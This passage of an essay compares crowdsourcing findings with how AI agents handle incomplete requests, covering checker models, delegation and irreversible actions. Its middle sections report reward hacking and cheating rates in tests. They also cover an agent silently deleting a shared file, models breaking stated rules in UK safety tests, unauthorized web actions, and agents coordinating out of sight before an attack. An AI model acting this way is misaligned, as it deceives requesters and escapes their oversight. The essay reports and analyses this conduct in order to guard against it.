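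This matters to a requester who uses one model to check another. Suppose an agent misreads 20% of requests. If a second model also misreads 20%, but independently, both will be wrong on only 4% of requests. If half of the agent's misreadings also fool the checker, both will be wrong on 10%. The checker still helps, but much less than the requester might think. (The 60% figure can't be used in this calculation, because it counts only cases in which both models were already wrong.)

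Both studies mainly used questions with known answers, which are more like difficult items than ambiguous ones. If a request leaves out a limit, a checker given only that request has no more information about the limit than the agent had, even if the two models are very different.

So a checker should get some information that the agent didn't have or may have ignored. In the disk-space example, a second model that sees only "free 50 gigabytes" and a report that 60 are now free will approve the work. If it also sees the list of files to be deleted and has to name any that have no other copy, it can notice that the measurements are among them. It should do this before the agent deletes anything. A program could do the same check by refusing to delete anything outside the temporary folder.

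Asking about one thing at a time also seems to help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their model checked work less reliably than crowd workers did, and that it did better with a specific question than with a general one about quality. It still had trouble judging whether an edit had changed the meaning. Current models are surely better at this, but "Did the agent change any file outside this folder?" will remain easier to answer than "Is this good?"

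Soylent's Verify step forced workers to be critical by making each one name at least one rewrite with bad style and at least one that changed the meaning. This may be partly why they threw out 15 good rewrites. A requester could similarly use a checking model to identify the agent's most doubtful assumption. That would produce some false alarms, but reading one assumption takes only a few seconds.

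### Agents that delegate to other agents

Many harnesses now let an agent hand parts of a job to other agents, which makes it a kind of requester. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an early version in which the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then taught the lead agent to give each of the others an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Guides for crowdsourcing requesters gave much the same advice.

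In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw on research about human organizations to explain how intent can get lost along a chain of agents. People at work have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without thinking critically. The researchers argue that AI models have a wide one, because they tend to comply with anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. A slightly wrong instruction may therefore pass from one agent to a second and then to a third without any of them questioning it.

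Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation. A senior person may overestimate what a junior one knows and so give incomplete instructions, while the junior person is reluctant to object. A capable agent could make the same mistake with a weaker one, which may be too sycophantic to challenge the request. The researchers want agents to recognize when a request is permitted but ambiguous, and then to question it or ask a person. They also want stricter controls on work that can't be undone, but they don't test these proposals.

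Some evidence of the problem comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied the records of failed runs from several systems. About a third of the failures were breakdowns between agents, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification. A somewhat larger share came from how people had specified the task and set up the system. In one run, a supervising agent told another to log in with an email address. The second agent had read that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and didn't mention the problem, and the supervisor didn't ask. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may communicate better.

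A requester's limits can get lost as a task passes from agent to agent. If each handover preserves a limit 90% of the time, the limit survives three handovers only 73% of the time (0.9³). The researcher might tell one agent to free 50 gigabytes and keep her measurements, and that agent might tell another only to "clear everything on the data disk that nobody has opened for a year". The second agent can follow this instruction perfectly and still delete the measurements.

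A simple precaution is to copy the requester's limits word for word into every handover, so that no agent has to summarize them. This adds little to the cost, and agents in AM-Bench nearly always kept to limits they had been given. But nobody seems to have tested it over a long chain of handovers, and some limits may confuse an agent whose part of the job doesn't involve them.

Copying doesn't help with limits that the requester never wrote down. If the second agent notices the old folder and asks the first agent for permission to delete it, the first agent may well answer even though it doesn't know either. The second agent then seems to have permission, and the researcher never hears about the question. The first agent should pass on to her any question about what she wants, unless her request already answers it.

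## How an agent's motives, knowledge and powers differ from a worker's

The workers in crowdsourcing experiments wanted to earn money, shared much everyday knowledge with the requester, and could ask friends for help. If they made a mistake, the requester got a bad label. AI agents differ on all these points, and each difference makes some crowdsourcing findings a poorer guide to agents.

### Pay, effort and the risk of rejection

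Workers have to decide whether a task is worth their time. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) reports a survey of Mechanical Turk workers with 148 usable responses. The minimum pay workers said they would accept averaged $13.72 an hour. They may accept less in practice, since the paper cites an earlier estimate that the median worker earned $1.77 an hour. About 26% said that difficulty in understanding a task affected whether they started it, and 32% said it affected how much effort they put in.

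Higher pay doesn't reliably produce better work. *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* (Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues, 2011) reports that in earlier studies, higher pay made workers more willing to accept a task, or faster, but not more accurate. In the paper's own experiment, presenting the task as a way to help others improved quality.

Another experiment from 2011 tested social and financial incentives on workers doing content analysis. Accuracy improved when the researchers combined money with a request to think about how other workers would answer. This should help with factual questions, but on an ambiguous item it would push workers towards the most common reading, which may not be the requester's.

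A requester can't offer an agent a bonus. The nearest equivalent is paying for a more capable model or more reasoning, which often improves work on difficult tasks but gives the agent no new information about what the requester wants.

Workers also worry about losing their pay. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed 1,092 comments by 391 American workers on Mechanical Turk's terms, and 437 of the comments concerned rejected work. One worker lost payment for supposedly skipping a survey's translation section, although the survey didn't have one. To reduce the risk, workers avoided unfamiliar requesters and preferred short, simple tasks with clear standards. One pointed out that a rejection hurts more after 25 minutes of work.

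Requesters therefore had a reason unrelated to quality for keeping tasks small. An agent doesn't bear this risk, so a requester can give it a whole job unless there is another reason to divide the work.

The comments seem to conflict with Wu and Quinn's experiment, in which workers avoided the one version of a task that explained what the requester would accept. Perhaps workers like clear standards but disliked that particular long page. Similarly, Huang, Fleisig and Klein's respondents wanted more examples and more detailed instructions, but most of Rothwell's workers didn't read the instructions they had. Neither conflict matters much for agents, which don't choose between tasks and normally receive all the instructions.

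### Passing the check instead of doing the job

An agent earns no wages, but training gives it tendencies of its own. Developers train models partly by having them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that pass a check, such as a set of tests for a program. An attempt that passes by a trick, which is called reward hacking, earns the same reward as one that does the job properly, so training can strengthen the trick. This can leave an agent with a habit of passing checks without fulfilling their purpose.

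Some models cheat much more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public record of the security company's tests, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, another Google model. The rates for the two Google models therefore differ almost eightfold. Gray Swan designed these scenarios to reveal cheating, so the rates are probably lower in everyday use.

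One scenario resembles the example of the researcher with the full disk. An agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

This looks like the work of Soylent's "Lazy Turker", but the cause is probably different. A worker who does the minimum gets the same money for less time. An agent has nothing else to do with its time, and some forms of cheating, such as tampering with the program that scores the work, may take more effort than an honest attempt. Higher pay or a stricter rejection policy might change the worker's behaviour, but neither would affect the agent. (The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because training that favours short answers could also make an agent cut corners.)

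An agent sometimes cheats even when it knows the rule. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five models tested cheated without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. Claude Mythos Preview made exceptions to rules it had recognized.

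These results are hard to reconcile with AM-Bench, where agents nearly always kept to stated limits. A likely explanation is that AM-Bench's agents could usually finish the task within the limits, whereas the cybersecurity tests were hard and the forbidden route may have been the easiest or only way to succeed. If so, stating a limit works well when the agent can readily finish the job within it. For a difficult job, the requester should also have the harness enforce the most important limits.

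Self-assessment is also less trustworthy with agents. In Dow and colleagues' experiment, workers who checked their own product reviews improved as much as those who got expert feedback. But when researchers asked the models in the British tests about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. A checklist may still help an agent catch something it missed, but the record of its actions is better evidence of whether it broke a rule.

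Workers, like agents, may do only what a requester measures, even when the requester wants something else. One worker in McInnis and colleagues' study used a character counter to write 50 characters more than a task's minimum. Workers told Huang, Fleisig and Klein that when a task had a minimum response time, they often just did other things until it had passed.

Whether a shortcut is cheating can depend on the requester's purpose. The US standards institute NIST describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test task with information that the testers didn't intend it to use. A tester measuring the agent's skill will object if it finds the answer online, but a developer who just wants a bug fixed may be glad that it did. A requester who cares how the agent gets the answer should therefore say so.

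### Norms that fill the gaps

People often fill gaps in instructions with norms they share. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains how this works in contracts and why machines may lack the support of shared norms.

A complete contract would set out what should happen in every possible situation. This is usually impossible because people can't foresee everything, writing down every term takes too much time, and a court can't enforce a term if nobody can tell whether it was broken. Sometimes people leave gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later and to renegotiate. Requesters leave gaps for much the same reasons, and a clarification request is a small renegotiation.

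Contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but the parties don't intend the seller to deliver if a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for peas that have rotted.

A machine that has only a stated goal can't draw on these terms. When OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, the system learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that gaps in a stated goal are routine and largely unavoidable, so researchers should find ways to build AI that can fill them as people do. They were writing about reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behaviour, but a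 request to an agent is incomplete in the same way.

Agents have changed since 2018 and now run on language models, which have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including contracts, court rulings and complaints about deleted files. The boat-racing system had learned only from the game, but a current language model has almost certainly learned that people don't expect to pay for rotten peas.

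The evidence partly supports this reply. The models in Yang and colleagues' tests reliably met many unstated requirements, especially about format. A model may even know more of the relevant norms than a crowd worker. Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016) found in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* that workers in India often needed someone to explain American slang and household appliances before they could do ordinary tasks. One kept a handwritten note by his desk that explained, among other things, how to look up the names of American states and cities.

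But an agent doesn't always act on what it knows. Most people would take more care with a system that others depend on, and a language model can explain why. Yet UnderSpecBench's agents went ahead about as often on shared systems as on contained ones. The cybersecurity tests are stronger evidence, because the models were given the rule and still broke it. Such failures need controls in the harness, because more explanation is unlikely to help an agent that already knows the norm.

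People also follow norms partly because someone enforces them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a contract can be enforced by a court or by the threat of losing a valuable relationship. A Mechanical Turk worker who ignored an obvious limit risked having the work rejected and ending up with a worse record. An agent has no record of its own to protect, though its developer may lose customers if it ignores such limits.

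No norm can fill some gaps in a request, such as whether the requester wants wolves labelled as dogs. Many of the hidden limits in AM-Bench were of this kind, so it provides little evidence about norms either way. It makes sense for a requester to leave out what any well-read stranger would know and include what only a close colleague would know.

### Workers who helped each other

Crowdsourcing experiments usually treat each worker as isolated. But when Gray and colleagues interviewed 118 workers in India and surveyed workers on four platforms, they found that many helped each other by phone, on forums and in person. One man asked a neighbour how to do unfamiliar tasks and which requesters answered questions. A married couple swapped tasks so that she did the ones that depended on language and he did the ones that needed an eye for design.

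About 10% of the workers surveyed said that when they didn't understand the instructions, they typically asked on a forum or blog, or turned to a friend or relative who did the same kind of work. Workers also told each other about good tasks. Gray and colleagues paid workers 25 cents to mark their location on a map, which took less than a minute, and asked how they had found the task. Of 4,856 responses, 41.3% came from people who had found it through a forum and 36.0% from people who had searched the platform. The forum figure probably overstates how often workers share tasks, because few tasks paid so well for so little work.

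So some workers had help that the experiments didn't record. The WingIt workers who couldn't ask the requester could still have asked each other, and may have done better than isolated workers would have. The difference is probably small, because most workers don't typically ask anyone, and few would consult a forum about a two-minute task. *The Collaboration and Communication Networks Within the Crowd* (2016), a talk based on the same research, adds that a large percentage of workers appear to be independent.

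Even a little contact between workers can affect a majority vote. Gray and colleagues warn that workers who discuss a task may give correlated answers, which can skew the result. Some of the shared interpretations that Kairam and Heer found could also have spread through discussion, though shared habits seem a simpler explanation.

The information workers exchanged matters more for the comparison with agents. They discussed particular requesters, including who approved work and who rejected it, so a worker could know something about a requester's habits before doing any task for them. An agent has to get this information from an instruction file or notes from earlier sessions instead of from experienced colleagues.

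Requesters benefited from these networks too. When McInnis and colleagues posted a task with a programming error, 36 workers emailed them within minutes and the researchers' ratings on Turkopticon fell sharply. They withdrew the task, replied to everyone, and ended the day with better ratings than before. If a requester gives a faulty instruction to 100 agents, each may work around the fault without mentioning it. Asking every agent to report anything that didn't work as described would give the requester some of the same warning.

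Agents may also communicate without their requester's knowledge, so running them separately doesn't guarantee that they work independently. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Mistakes that can't be thrown away

A requester who gets a wrong label from a crowd worker can discard it and pay for another. An agent may delete a file, send an email or buy something, and the requester may be unable to undo the action.

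Crowdsourcing research has little to offer here because most task pages gave workers little power. Someone labelling pictures of dogs could choose "yes" or "no" but couldn't delete the pictures. The page enforced many of the requester's limits without written instructions, so researchers mostly measured accuracy and had little reason to measure compliance. One of the few exceptions is Soylent's "Eager Beaver", who changed more than the writer wanted, though even then the writer could ignore the suggestion.

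Agents with internet access can do harm outside the requester's files. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes unauthorized online actions by agents in a British safety evaluation.

When an agent can do permanent harm, its error rate on irreversible actions matters more than its average error rate. If workers label 10,000 images and get 1% wrong, the requester has 100 bad labels, which may hardly affect the result. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, about 80 would be irreversible, going by Anthropic's estimate of 0.8% for its customers' software. If the agent gets 1% of those wrong, the requester can expect roughly one permanent mistake, which could matter more than everything the agent did right.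 Average accuracy, which most crowdsourcing experiments report, is a poor measure of this risk.

Some crowdsourcing methods therefore have to be applied before agents act. A requester can collect labels from five workers and keep the majority answer, but a vote on deleting a folder has to come before any agent deletes it. Five agents could each list what they would delete, and the harness could hold back any deletion that isn't on every list. This would catch occasional slips but not misunderstandings the agents share.

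Requesters can also restrict what an agent can do, much as the task page restricts a worker. They can give it a copy of the files to work on, let it save emails only as drafts, and limit its spending. These restrictions hold even if the agent misreads or ignores the request. But they make the agent less useful, since someone then has to send the emails, so they make most sense for actions that are hard to reverse.

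### Patience and cheap repetition

Some differences favour the agent. Many of the workers in Doroudi and colleagues' experiment quit during the longer training. An agent won't quit because the preparation is tedious, and it can read 16 slides of instructions before it labels an image. Findings that long preparation drove workers away reflect the value of people's time, so they shouldn't discourage anyone from preparing an agent thoroughly.

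Some methods that were too expensive with workers may also be practical with agents. In Revolt, for example, workers explain and sort every disputed item, which would cost far less with models. The main weakness would be a lack of variety, since copies of one model may not disagree about the items that matter.

An agent will patiently repeat a task, but the requester still has to read whatever it produces. A requester can get 50 drafts of a report from an agent for the price of one from a freelancer, but comparing them could take longer than writing the report. Such repetition is most useful when a program or a quick look is enough to pick out the good results.

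### Workers who use AI themselves

Most of the crowdsourcing experiments described here date from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so their workers almost certainly read the instructions and did the tasks without a language model. Researchers running new experiments can't assume this, because a worker can paste a task into a chatbot and submit the answer, and the requester may not be able to tell.

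Workers' use of chatbots would distort a new comparison between workers and agents. If both groups respond to clearer instructions in the same way, the reason may be that the same model did much of the work in both. Chatbot use could also reverse some older results. Workers who paste the whole page into a chatbot no longer save time by skipping the instructions, so many more of them might pass a test like Rothwell's geography quiz. Five workers who use the same chatbot may make the same mistake, which would make their majority vote less reliable than it looks.

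Researchers who want a human baseline now have to watch people work, or use tasks that a chatbot can't do. Both are harder to arrange than posting a task online, and people who know they're being watched may read the instructions more carefully than workers did in 2015.
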